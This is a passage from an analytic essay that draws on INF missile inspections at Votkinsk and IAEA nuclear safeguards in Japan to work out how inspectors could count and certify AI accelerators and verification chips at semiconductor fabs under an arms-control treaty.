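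The memorandum, in the Federation of American Scientists text, added a procedure for disagreements over items the inspectors wanted to bring to the site. The inspectors' leader could explain why the team needed an item, but if the host's escort remained unconvinced, the item did not go to the site. Both then had to record their views in writing for their governments.

For the permanent equipment at Votkinsk and Magna, the inspecting party sent an inventory at least ten days before delivery and matched each item to the agreed list. After an examination at the airport, both sides sealed the cargo. They checked the seals together at the plant and signed a joint inventory before installation began. The inspecting party had to hand over the installation drawings and operating manuals and discuss them with the host before using them. The host could watch the equipment being installed, tested and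 operated. If the equipment was found at any point to be capable of anything other than its inspection task, it had to be removed from the country.

The inspecting party also had a right to use data authentication devices, which mark a camera's or sensor's output so that the recipient can tell if someone has altered it. But the memorandum let either side install them only after both had agreed on their characteristics and use.

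At missile bases, American inspectors could use neutron detectors to tell the two missiles apart, because their warheads gave off neutrons in different amounts and patterns. The United States had to bring three detectors into the country, and the Soviet Union chose one to buy. The Soviets then had 30 days from receiving that detector to decide whether to allow the type. They could also partly dismantle the other two if they did no damage, and the Americans could test those two afterwards to check that they still worked. Because the host chose which detector to keep, hiding anything in only one or two of the three was risky.

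The neutron readings were hard to interpret without a reference, so the host had to present nine canisters of each missile type, from which the Americans picked two to measure. They then chose one of each type for the host to open, to confirm that the reference missiles were what the host claimed. In later inspections, a missile counted as an SS-25 if every reading was within 50 per cent of the reference. Otherwise the host had to open the canister. The inspectors also chose one canister to be opened at the end of each inspection, whatever the readings.

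### The dispute of March 1990

In June 1989 the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans would have their cargo scanner "soon". According to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the history, that month the Americans still had to deliver and test the machine, and the Soviets still had to finish its buildings and give their approvals. Most of the machine was in place by mid-November, but the X-ray source was not installed until January 1990, after the governments had signed the memorandum.

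In February the Americans declared CargoScan ready. Late that month, Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, answered point by point, citing the treaty and the memorandum, but did not persuade them. *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports the Soviet complaint that some technical details did not match the memorandum exactly. The underlying concern was that the machine might photograph more of the missile than it needed to.

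On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured the canister, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a heated inspection building in the American compound, where it stayed for eight days while officials in Washington and Moscow discussed what to do. Lifflander writes that the two sides guarded it together and the Soviet soldiers put their rifles on the floor while everyone threw a foam football around.

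The plant was under pressure to deliver because its customer, the Soviet defence ministry, fined it for delays. The Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether they would help pay.

On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar would leave without a scan and that others would follow. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights, had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened. The Soviets opened it. Lifflander and his colleagues shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, which meant that it was an SS-25. The railcar then left. Two more followed that day after inspectors had examined them by hand, again without X-rays and over American objections, according to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the history. (The Los Angeles Times put the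 departures on Saturday, 10 March, but Lifflander and the official history both give the 9th.)

Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times described the letter as probably the highest-level complaint yet under the treaty, and linked it to fears that conservative critics would use the dispute against the next arms treaties. Even so, Lifflander recalls that the Americans classed the incident as an "ambiguity" and not a violation.

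Experts from both governments, led by George Look for the Americans and Lev Kokurin for the Soviets, spent five days at Votkinsk going through the procedures and technical questions with the people who ran the site. The history does not list the changes they agreed on, but it reports that the changes met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan able to do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles.

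### Eight opened canisters a year

Peterson could ask for the canister to be opened because the protocol let the inspectors look inside eight canisters a year, whether or not CargoScan was working. The missile had to stay in its canister, and the escort had to be present throughout. In a May 1988 minute, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the governments had agreed that inspectors would measure the stages with an optical or mechanical device, but they still hadn't settled on one when they signed the memorandum 19 months later. The lack of a device mattered little in March 1990, because the inspectors could count the stages by torchlight.

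Eight viewings a year deter cheating because the inspectors can choose at random which canisters to open. If a plant ships 50 missiles in a year and one is banned, eight random viewings have a 16 per cent chance of finding it. With five banned missiles, the chance of finding at least one is about 60 per cent, and with ten it is about 86 per cent. A single discovery would prove a violation, so a government that wanted enough SS-20s to matter militarily would be taking a large risk. Opening a canister could also expose a trick designed to fool the X-ray machine, such as a false casing around a shorter stage.

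But the inspectors had to spread their viewings out. The treaty year began on 1 June, so if they had used all eight by Christmas, the host would have known that it could ship anything until the following June without having to open a canister. The chances above assume that the host cannot predict when the next viewing will come.

### Lessons for an instrument at a chip plant

The governments had specified the area to be scanned, the speed of the railcar and even the steps for reading the radiation detectors, but they still disagreed about whether the machine was ready. The imaging rules covered breakdowns but included no joint test of a new machine before it entered service. Once the experts had the machine in front of them, they dealt with the objections in five days, which suggests that a trial run in January could have avoided most of the trouble. At a chip plant, the parties should agree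 on the procedure before the instrument arrives, then test the instrument together on a sample chip and sign the results before any production lot depends on it.

They also need a substitute check, preferably one that doesn't require complicated equipment. Without the right to open a canister, the Americans would have had to choose between delaying Soviet missile production and letting an unidentified missile leave the plant. The plant's fines show why an agreement should state who pays when a dispute delays a shipment, since a fab's customers are unlikely to be more patient than the Soviet defence ministry.

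CargoScan's narrow strips are harder to copy for chips. The inspectors knew which dimension would identify an SS-20 and where to find it, so they didn't need an image of the rest of the missile. A hardware trojan could be anywhere on a chip, so inspectors would need to see the whole circuit. If they agreed to examine only part of it, they would be telling the host where to hide a trojan. Showing the whole circuit is less of a concession for a verification chip, because both parties have already approved the layout. But a sufficiently detailed image could also reveal some of the fab's secrets, which are in how it makes the transistors and wiring.

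## How the IAEA inspects plants that make nuclear fuel

IAEA inspectors check whether a state has diverted uranium or plutonium from its civilian plants to a bomb. Because a few kilograms of plutonium could leave a plant unnoticed in an ordinary car, they have to work inside, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk could work from outside the fence. They find out how much material the plant holds and check that none is missing. According to the Japan Safeguards Office's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), Japan receives more IAEA inspection than any other country, and the inspectors' work at its plants varies widely with the material.

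Some plants make fuel from low-enriched uranium, which nobody can use in a bomb without enriching it further. Others make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. The plutonium comes from reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and separate out what is still useful.

### The material balance

The IAEA's basic method is material accountancy, which works like a shop's stocktaking. The plant's operator measures and records all nuclear material that enters or leaves. About once a year, the operator stops production, clears out the machines as far as it can and measures all the nuclear material on site. In Japan, the operator reports these figures to the national regulator. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation that does most of the state's own inspections, checks them against reports from other plants, and the foreign ministry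 sends them to the IAEA.

The figures go into a simple equation:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts) − (shipments + closing inventory)

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships or discards 180. According to its books, 520 kilograms should be left. If the plant measures 517 at the stocktaking, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

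A 3-kilogram gap between the plant's records and its measured stock can appear without theft, because every measurement has an error and powder sticks to the insides of machines, where it is hard to measure. How large a gap inspectors should treat as suspicious depends on the smallest amount of plutonium that matters and how well the plant can measure it.

The IAEA bases the amount inspectors try to detect on the "significant quantity", which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, including production losses. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 2.4 kilograms, inspectors could investigate any gap above 4 kilograms between the recorded and measured amounts. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large about one year in 20 at a plant with no plutonium missing. If 8 kilograms were missing, there would also be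 about a 1 in 20 chance that the gap would fall below 4 kilograms and not be investigated.

Large plants cannot measure their plutonium that precisely. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium, and 2.4 kilograms is 0.03 per cent of that. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, write that everyone involved knew from the start that measurements alone could not reliably reveal the loss of a significant quantity at a plant of this size. Calculating the balance every month helps to detect a sudden theft. But someone who took 700 grams a month would have 8 kilograms within a year, and could stay within the measurement error each month.

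The IAEA also has to notice a loss before the state could turn the material into a weapon. Its timeliness goal is one month for separated plutonium and a year for low-enriched uranium. This is the main reason inspectors visit some plants much more often than others.

The equation uses the operator's own figures, which an operator who had diverted plutonium would falsify. So the inspectors audit the books, count the containers and check their numbers, measure some of them with radiation detectors, and send small samples to a laboratory. They also compare what one plant says it shipped with what the next says it received. Differences often have innocent causes. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA found that the operator was filtering its samples before analysis. This removed specks of undissolved fuel, so the total could be wrong even if the laboratory measured every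 sample perfectly. Ehinger and Johnson report that the plutonium in those specks probably explained part of the difference between the reactors' figures and the plant's.

### Cameras and seals

Measuring plutonium takes time and exposes people to radiation, so inspectors try not to measure the same canister twice. After measuring a canister, they either close it with a seal, which can't prevent theft but shows if anyone has opened it, or store it under cameras. On their next visit, they examine the seals and review the pictures. If they find nothing wrong, the earlier measurement still holds. This unbroken record that an item is the same one and that nobody has changed it is called continuity of knowledge.

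If a camera fails or a seal breaks, the record has a gap, and inspectors may have to remeasure all the material that the camera or seal covered. From 1988 to 1992, a forum of more than 50 specialists, called LASCAR, worked out how the IAEA might inspect Rokkasho. According to Ehinger and Johnson, it advised giving hard-to-reach material two separate forms of protection, so that inspectors would not need to remeasure it.

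Inspectors need a different arrangement for material that is being moved. At Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF), a MOX plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, an instrument built into the crane system gives them a measurement of each canister entering or leaving the powder store without anyone being there. *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, by Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, describes how it works. As a canister passes, the instrument counts the neutrons from the plutonium, a sensor registers the canister's direction, and a camera photographs its number. The system, which the plant began developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1988, was one of the first of its kind.

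Inspectors monitor the storage ponds at Rokkasho with a similar combination of cameras and radiation detectors. Twelve cameras watch the used fuel from above. Detectors in the unloading canals show whether fuel is coming in or going out. They can distinguish fuel from other radioactive parts because those parts give off gamma rays but no neutrons. Inspectors use six underwater cameras to confirm that the transport casks leave empty and that nobody has put a shield in front of the detectors.

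Rokkasho has about 70 camera systems, which Ehinger and Johnson think is too many. Even with software to help, inspectors spend a great deal of time reviewing the images. Ehinger and Johnson considered the IAEA's most valuable resource at the plant to be trained inspectors who knew what they were looking at.

A fab could use most of these methods with little change. Inspectors could seal a carrier of 25 wafers, photograph its number at each doorway, and later confirm that it was the same carrier.

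### Low-enriched uranium plants

A significant quantity of low-enriched uranium contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At 4 per cent enrichment, that is nearly two tonnes of uranium, and a state that took it would still have to enrich it further. The IAEA can therefore visit plants that handle low-enriched uranium at intervals, or at short notice.

The IAEA switched to short-notice inspections at Japan's low-enriched uranium plants in January 2005, under a system called integrated safeguards. It offers this system to a state once it has found no sign that declared material is missing or that the state is hiding other material or activities. It reached that conclusion about Japan in June 2004. Under integrated safeguards, inspectors can visit less often, as long as the operator cannot predict when they will come.

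A surprise visit is of little use if the operator can adjust its records while the inspectors are on their way. The Japan Safeguards Office therefore passes on "mailbox" data from these plants and from those that handle plutonium. The data are the operator's declarations of what it holds, made before it knows an inspection is coming. The operator can't change them afterwards, and the inspectors check the plant against them. The office says integrated safeguards have saved the IAEA a good deal of work at low-enriched uranium plants, though operators must now be ready for inspectors at short notice.

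### Monthly inspections at a plutonium fuel plant

PFPF, built in 1987, made fuel for two experimental reactors, Joyo and Monju. It could produce about 5 tonnes of MOX a year, containing about a tonne of plutonium. Machines did most of the work inside glove boxes, sealed cabinets that keep the powder away from people. The automation protected the staff but made it harder for inspectors to reach the material.

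Because of the one-month goal for plutonium, inspectors came every month. Nagatani and colleagues measure the work in person-days (one inspector at the plant for one day). Each of the 11 ordinary inspections took two days and 14 person-days, for a total of 154 person-days a year. The annual stocktaking replaced the twelfth inspection. It lasted three days and took about 25 person-days according to Nagatani and colleagues, or about 30 according to *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*, a set of slides by Asano, Takahashi and colleagues from the same team.

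The monthly inspections were much lighter than the annual one. According to the slides, when planning their measurements the inspectors accepted an 80 per cent chance of missing a diversion in a monthly inspection and a 10 per cent chance in the annual one. In the monthly inspections, they relied on the cameras in the stores and measured nothing there. In the processing area, they calculated the material unaccounted for, and if the figure was acceptable they could cut the number of items they measured to about a third.

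The operator also stopped production for 25 days a year so that the inspections could go smoothly. Its staff spent over 350 person-days a year helping the inspectors, more than twice the time the inspectors spent at the plant. A stoppage like this would be very expensive for a fab, since its machines normally run around the clock.

### What integrated safeguards changed at PFPF

Japan's reactors and uranium plants got integrated safeguards first. Extending them to plutonium was harder because a state can use plutonium directly in a weapon, so the IAEA kept its goal of detecting any diversion within one month. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF), had to find a way to meet that goal with fewer inspector days.

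It proposed to declare its figures more often, for example weekly, so that the inspectors could calculate the MUF just as often from their own office. Instruments throughout the plant would send them readings to check the figures against. In place of the 11 scheduled visits, two inspectors would come on fewer than ten randomly chosen days a year, and production would continue while they worked.

Asano and colleagues set out the timetable for such a day. At 8.30 in the morning, half an hour before material starts to move, the inspectors announce themselves. The operator has 15 to 20 minutes to print a list of everything in the plant, and by 8.50 it also has to say which items it plans to process that day. By 9.00 the inspectors have chosen what to measure. They begin with items about to go into a glove box, so that the plant can have them back quickly. If a chosen item is already in a glove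 box, they set up portable cameras around the box and measure the item when it comes out.

The planned effort for these random visits was 20 person-days a year, down from 154. Including the annual stocktaking, which was initially unchanged, the total would fall from about 184 person-days to about 50. But the random visits cover less, because inspectors check only a randomly chosen part of the plant. They leave the waste and the powder stuck in the machines until the annual stocktaking or a break between production runs.

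These figures come from a plan of about 2007, before the inspectors had rehearsed the procedure. The Japan Safeguards Office says integrated safeguards began at the site in 2008 but does not give the number of person-days they took. The plant's work has also changed a good deal since then. Japan is decommissioning Monju, and Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* reported in April 2026 that Joyo, which has not run since 2007, would not restart that year as planned.

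### Continuous inspection

Under continuous inspection, IAEA inspectors are present or on call whenever a plant is processing nuclear material, rather than visiting monthly. The IAEA developed this approach at reprocessing plants, where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid and is hard to measure at any one moment.

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley, New York. The plant processed fuel for customers who had money at stake in how much plutonium it recovered, so they often sent independent agents to watch the measurements and record the readings. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the IAEA copied this arrangement. Its inspectors lived near the plant during two processing runs and came in for the important measurements. At that stage they did little more than read the operator's instruments, but the plant was already used to outsiders doing this.

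At the Karlsruhe plant, which operated from 1971 to 1990 and produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, inspectors were on duty or on call 24 hours a day. Pens recorded the state of the plant's tanks on moving strips of paper. Inspectors copied readings for 25 tanks by hand and could see at a glance what the plant was doing. The operator could have falsified one chart but would have had trouble making many charts agree. Ehinger and Johnson found the plant easier to understand than later ones, where inspectors had to search databases.

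At the larger Tokai reprocessing plant, which opened in 1978, the IAEA had one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant was running, and more for the monthly inventory. Covering three shifts every day of the year would take nearly 1,100 person-days, about six times what PFPF needed under the old system. The inspectors also needed to understand what they saw. In 1987, after almost a decade at Tokai, the IAEA began an improvement plan that revealed how poorly it understood the plant's operations.

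Ehinger and Johnson suggest that the mix of inspectors and instruments depends partly on a plant's location. A plant within easy reach of Vienna could rely more on inspectors. Rokkasho is remote, so it has more than 50 unattended measuring and monitoring systems. Inspectors still work there, and the Japan Safeguards Office mentions daily meetings at the plant between the IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate. Inspectors also make short-notice visits to check that the plant is operating as declared, which partly makes up for the limits of the material balance.

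### Planning the instruments while the plant is being built

Tokai's designers had not planned for inspection, and the IAEA had almost no say in the design. Ehinger and Johnson report that equipment added in early attempts to retrofit the plant was unusable or inadequate. Laying data cables in a finished plant was nearly impossible, and the parties gave up on an automatic sampling system because installing it would have cost too much and disrupted the plant.

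J-MOX, a MOX plant beside the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, is an attempt to do better. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which owns both plants, designed it to make up to 130 tonnes of fuel a year for ordinary power reactors, more than 25 times as much as PFPF. The IAEA set up a project for J-MOX in 2005, five years before construction began. *J-MOX Project*, a 2024 paper by Chew, Emmer and colleagues from the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and the company, describes a fully automated plant with more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, most of which will send their data to a central server.

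The three organisations divide ownership and maintenance of this equipment. That saves money and space, but the IAEA has to be sure that nobody can alter the readings it takes from a machine it doesn't own. A joint technical committee, which has met twice a year since 2006, approves the requirements, designs and test results for shared equipment before work moves to the next stage. Since 2023 the staff have also held video meetings every two weeks. The company has shown the inspectors a three-dimensional model of the plant so they can agree where an instrument should go before the room is built.

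They also test instruments at other plants first. *JAEA's Contribution to Development of J-MOX Safeguards System* (Nagatani, Kawasue and colleagues, 2014) describes two instruments that Los Alamos built for Japan's regulator, one to measure finished fuel assemblies and one to measure samples of powder and other loose material. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency tested both on real MOX at its own plants and found that they met the IAEA's requirements.

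Planning inspections early causes problems when construction is late. Construction of J-MOX began in October 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and restarted only in September 2022. For the decade after the accident, the main building got little further than its foundations. In 2024 Chew and colleagues were still revising an inspection plan first drafted in 2006. They worried that equipment would age in storage and that its software would be out of date before the plant opened. The cameras were less of a problem because the IAEA could use them elsewhere.

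The company was then aiming to finish in the second half of 2024, although the regulator had not yet allowed it to install the equipment. JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, gives a later target of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. The reprocessing plant that will supply the plutonium is also unfinished. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a reprint of a September Japan Times article, reports that the reprocessing plant's completion has been delayed repeatedly. So J-MOX shows how to plan for inspection when designing a plant, but in late 2026 nobody yet knew how well those plans would work in production.

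### The laboratory at Rokkasho

Radiation detectors can measure plutonium inside a closed container, but laboratory analysis is more accurate. The IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant since 2005. It analyses samples from the plant, mostly solutions of uranium, plutonium or both. Chemists measure the concentration of each element and its mix of isotopes. Inspectors then use the concentration and the volume of solution in the tank to calculate how much plutonium is there.

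The inspectors choose which tanks to sample. The operator's automatic system then fills a small vial and sends it to the laboratory through a pneumatic tube. Because the operator could use the system to substitute a sample, the IAEA added equipment that tracks each vial from the laboratory to the tank and back, and confirms that the liquid came from the right tank. Ehinger and Johnson found the system better than any before it, but it cannot sample many tanks at once and needs a lot of planning ahead, which makes surprise sampling difficult. The inspectors adapted by checking the inventory about every ten days with fewer samples each time.

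The IAEA's members of the team are both inspectors and chemists, according to an IAEA vacancy notice reposted on Impactpool, *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*. The Japanese staff come from NMCC, which employs 40 chemical analysts across this laboratory and its own at Tokai, according to its *Human and Financial Resources*. NMCC's website says that both sides use the same building but analyse samples independently to reach their own conclusions. They have to control the instruments and software in a way that preserves this independence. A Japanese list of support projects from June 2026 still includes the laboratory.

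The IAEA's main laboratory is at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, considered what would happen if the Rokkasho laboratory had to close while the plant was running. They concluded that sending the samples to other laboratories would be impractical because there would be too many samples, and each needs preparation before it can travel. An on-site laboratory also produces results sooner, which matters when the goal is to notice a loss within a month, and it leaves fewer chances to tamper with samples in transit. Its chemists can work with larger samples than the small dried ones sent to Seibersdorf, and the leftover solution goes back into the plant.

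So far the laboratory has handled fewer samples than its builders expected. An IAEA (2012) fact sheet reports that it handled about 80 a year and could handle 350 if the plant ran at full capacity. The IAEA's Seibersdorf laboratory was receiving about 600 samples of nuclear material a year from the rest of the world.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre set up similar laboratories for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, at Sellafield in England and La Hague in France, both sites of large reprocessing plants. According to a tenth-anniversary notice on CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, analysts and inspectors there checked samples independently of the operator, and the centre helped set up the laboratory at Rokkasho. Britain has since left Euratom and stopped reprocessing at Sellafield, so the notice is evidence only of past practice there. But three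 operators in three countries accepted an inspectors' laboratory on their sites. A fab's owner might prefer one too, since test chips and unfinished wafers would never have to leave the plant.

### Where the comparison fails

IAEA inspectors can add up the plutonium in a hundred canisters and compare the total with the plant's records, because kilograms of the same composition are interchangeable. This kind of accounting can't verify how a chip functions, because two chips can have the same size, weight and number of transistors but differ in a single connection that makes one of them report false information. If 25 wafers enter a fab and 25 leave, the count balances even if someone has altered all of them.

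Random visits are also less useful for chips. An inspector who arrives days after someone takes plutonium can still discover that it is missing. But if someone swaps a mask and puts the right one back before the inspector arrives, the inspector will see only the correct mask. The change is still in the wafer, covered by later layers. Inspectors at a fab would have to watch the relevant steps as they happen, as the shift inspectors did at Tokai, or find the change later by taking chips apart.

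The IAEA has a more relevant precedent in design verification, which means checking that a plant matches its drawings. A hidden pipe could carry plutonium solution away unmeasured, much as a hidden circuit could leak data. Rokkasho had far too many pipes and tanks to check them all. Ehinger and Johnson describe how the inspectors ranked them by importance, examined all of the most important features and took a small random sample of the least important. The inspectors picked out just under 100 of the hundreds of tanks as important for safeguards and helped calibrate them. They also traced the critical pipes, scanned rooms with a laser so that they could detect later changes, and made random checks just before the builders sealed the rooms. Inspecting the rooms again would be very difficult once the plant had handled radioactive material.

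Inspectors can follow a pipe by eye, but the smallest parts of a chip are visible only under an electron microscope. Checking a plant against its design drawings also does not catch every fault. The tank where Rokkasho first measures dissolved fuel was so important that the Japanese had built an exact copy to study beforehand. In the real tank, sleeves around the measuring tubes trapped air bubbles, which made the pressure gauges give wrong readings. The sleeves were part of the design, so comparing the tank with the drawing would not have revealed the problem. The operator discovered it only by testing the tank before the plant handled any nuclear material, and had to cut the sleeves away at great expense.

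## Choosing between a count of chips and a certificate of their integrity

Inspectors at a fab could certify either that no more than a certain number of chips of one kind left the plant, or that every chip they passed matches the reference design. These two tasks require inspectors to watch different things, so the parties have to decide which they need before they negotiate over access.

A cap on AI chips, also called AI accelerators, requires a count. If two states agree to make no more than a million a year and one secretly makes another 100,000, it has broken the agreement even if every chip is flawless. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows a limit on annual output because a state with a lot of spare production capacity could leave the treaty and quickly build up its stock of chips. For verification chips, integrity matters more than the count. A fab that makes too many power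 sensors does little harm, provided that the ones in the data centres report correctly.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways of tracking AI chips, which show the same split. If cameras watch the data centres, the main risk is that some chips never arrived there, which a count at the fab would help reveal. If the chips report their own location, integrity matters more, since anyone who extracts the secret key that signs the reports can fake the location.

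Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* sets a separate goal for each claim. Inspectors should be able to confirm that not many advanced AI chips are in use at undeclared locations, and that not many of the declared chips lack the design features the agreement requires. "Not many" is a sensible standard for a cap, because losing track of a few dozen chips would hardly matter. A large accelerator measures about 800 square millimetres, so roughly 65 fit on a wafer. A state that wanted 10,000 undeclared chips would have to hide more than six full lots.

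The number of altered verification chips a state can tolerate depends on what an altered chip can do. If sensors are attached to individual accelerators, a state would need thousands of altered ones to hide a large training run. But one altered chip in the right server might be enough to copy a company's model, so a state that fears theft will want the number to be much closer to zero.

The two claims also differ in how much of the plant they cover. To certify that no more than a million accelerators were shipped, inspectors have to know about every production line that could make one, both at this plant and at every other capable fab, including lines that work for other customers. An integrity certificate covers only the lots that inspectors followed. Other chips may leave the plant unexamined, as long as nobody installs a chip without a certificate.

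### Smuggling and sabotage

At Votkinsk, the Americans were guarding against a missile that the Soviet Union would have kept for itself and hidden. Inspectors could identify the missile by its length, and it had to pass through the gate to be of any use. A state that exceeds a cap on accelerators cheats in much the same way, although accelerators are smaller than missiles.

With verification chips, the host may want the other side to receive the altered item. The altered chip would leave through the main gate in the correct box with the correct papers, and an inspector who measured it there would not detect the change. The danger may even come from what is brought into the plant, if someone carries a few altered dies into the packaging room and leaves with the genuine ones. The INF inspectors had no reason to search what came into Votkinsk.

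A state that receives the chips can cut open as many as it likes, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk could never take an SS-25 back to the United States. This doesn't help with the chips that the host installs in its own data centres, where the fear is that they under-report. The inspecting party may never handle these chips after they leave the plant, so for these chips it depends most on what its inspectors saw there.

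### Why an integrity certificate still needs a count

Examining a chip destroys it, so inspectors cannot examine every chip, and a certificate will be based partly on samples. A sample supports a conclusion only about the batch it came from. If inspectors choose their samples from 60,000 chips and the host later delivers 60,500, then 500 chips had no chance of being chosen, and those could be the altered ones.

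A count also makes substitution harder. A host that slips 100 altered chips into a delivery has to remove 100 genuine ones, or the total will be 100 too high. It then has to get rid of the genuine chips without anyone noticing, so inspectors can catch either the swap or the disposal.

Spare genuine chips are also a risk, because someone who wants to defeat a sensor would like a few hundred to practise on. Plants that make smart-card chips already plan for this. *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025) describes thieves who want "unregistered or defect devices" so that they can study how a chip works and look for weaknesses. A defective chip is often good enough for this, because a die that failed one electrical test still contains nearly all of the circuitry.

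### The books for one lot

Take a lot of 25 wafers, each 300 millimetres across, carrying verification chips of 25 square millimetres. Dividing the area of the wafer by the area of a die gives 2,827, but squares leave gaps around the edge of a circle. A common approximation subtracts them:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of each die. The result is 2,827 − 133, or about 2,690, though slightly fewer in practice because the dies must be spaced apart for sawing. The fab knows the exact number, since its machines print the same grid on every wafer.

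Suppose the fab uses up one wafer in process checks, for example by cutting it open to examine the layers. The other 24 wafers yield 60,000 dies that pass their electrical tests.

| | Wafers | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 25 | 67,250 |
| Used up in process checks | 1 | 2,690 |
| Tested | 24 | 64,560 |
| Passed | | 60,000 |
| Rejected, to be destroyed | | 4,560 |

The arithmetic resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant, but dies are separate objects and don't stick to the insides of machines, so the books should balance exactly. Any chips that inspectors take apart come out of the 60,000 and need their own line in the books.

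Suppose the host makes a 26th wafer and doesn't declare it. At the same yield (the share of dies that work), it would produce about 2,500 working chips. The books still balance because they start from 25 wafers. If the host adds the extra chips to the delivery, the inspectors will count 62,500 instead of 60,000. If the host instead swaps the extra wafer for one of the declared 24, the totals may look right, and the inspectors can detect the swap only if they have an unbroken record of each wafer's identity.

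Inspectors could compare the number of wafers in the lot with the number printed with each of the product's masks. The host would still need to explain some differences, because fabs sometimes strip off a badly printed film and print it again. Counting blank wafers as they enter the plant wouldn't help much, since a fab also uses large numbers of them for other products and for testing its machines.

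Chips could also be hidden in a wafer used up in process checks. A technician might cut a narrow strip from it and leave more than 2,000 dies intact. Inspectors could ask for the pieces and weigh them, but the weight alone would not show whether missing silicon was dies or dust from the saw. A blank 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams and the silicon under one die about 0.045 grams, so one missing gram could be about 22 dies.

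If 100 rejected dies disappear before they are destroyed, the inspectors will find 4,460 in the bin instead of 4,560. Someone could replace the missing dies with blank pieces of silicon, so the inspectors would have to examine some of the pieces they count. They could also compare the bin with the tester's map, which records whether each die on each wafer passed. The map would show a mismatch even if the host moved 100 rejects into the delivery and adjusted both totals to fit.

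A false yield figure helps a cheating host only if somebody can take chips out of the reject bin. Suppose the host declares that 59,000 dies passed and 5,560 failed, but 1,000 of the rejects are good chips. The total is still 64,560. If both sides watch all 5,560 go into the shredder, the host has only destroyed 1,000 of its own chips. Inspectors therefore need to watch the destruction closely, but they can be less strict about checking why each die failed.

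None of these checks would catch a host that replaces good chips one for one with altered copies and smuggles the originals out. Inspectors can use a perfect balance to identify which chips their certificate covers, but they still have to determine what is in the silicon.

### Plants that already count every die

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products, fabs that make security chips keep books of this kind and let outsiders examine their procedures. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, the company's certification covers everything from mask design to wafer storage, shipment and scrap. *Site certification*, a list kept by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), includes certificates issued in March 2025 for fabs belonging to TSMC, Samsung and the Taiwanese company UMC. According to BSI's *United Microelectronics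 Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A* (2025), the UMC certificate extends to wafer testing and the destruction of scrap.

Some plants in China are certified too. In November 2025 ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, certified two fabs that the Chinese company Hua Hong runs in Wuxi, near Shanghai (ANSSI, 2025). A French laboratory, Serma Safety & Security, evaluated them. A Chinese chipmaker has therefore already submitted its plants' security arrangements to a Western government, for commercial reasons and without a treaty.

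Fei, a quality engineer at Hua Hong, describes a "zero balance" rule, under which staff keep each customer's sensitive items separate and trace them device by device. Either an automated system or two employees must confirm every transfer, including transfers of defective devices. *Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2023) sets out the same rule for a packaging and testing plant in Taiwan. The plant tracks every device until it ships or destroys it, treats rejected dies as items to protect, and has a dedicated scrap room with cameras.

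An inspectorate could adopt much of this paperwork, but not its assumption that the plant's own management and government can be trusted. Fei and Hsu both list burglars, hackers, careless staff and bribed employees as threats, but neither lists management or government. Two employees can watch each other, but both will sign if their employer orders the swap. Under a treaty, one of the two people at each handover would therefore have to be an inspector.

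The certificates also establish less than a treaty would need. They cover a plant's procedures for a period of years, not the chips in any particular lot. The certificate for a German plant, BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026), runs until June 2028 and expressly gives no warranty of the site. Fei and Hsu both mention measures to protect the production machines, but neither counts the machines' integrity among the assets at stake. A state worried about sabotage would rank it among the most important.

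### Pockets, parcels and waste

An obvious objection to counting is that the chips are too small to guard. All 60,000 good dies from the example lot, at the full thickness of the wafer, have a volume of about 1.2 litres, and a hundred would fit easily in a matchbox. Staff leave a fab every day with bags and coats, and lorries take away parcels, broken equipment and waste. Searching all of it would be intrusive and would still miss things.

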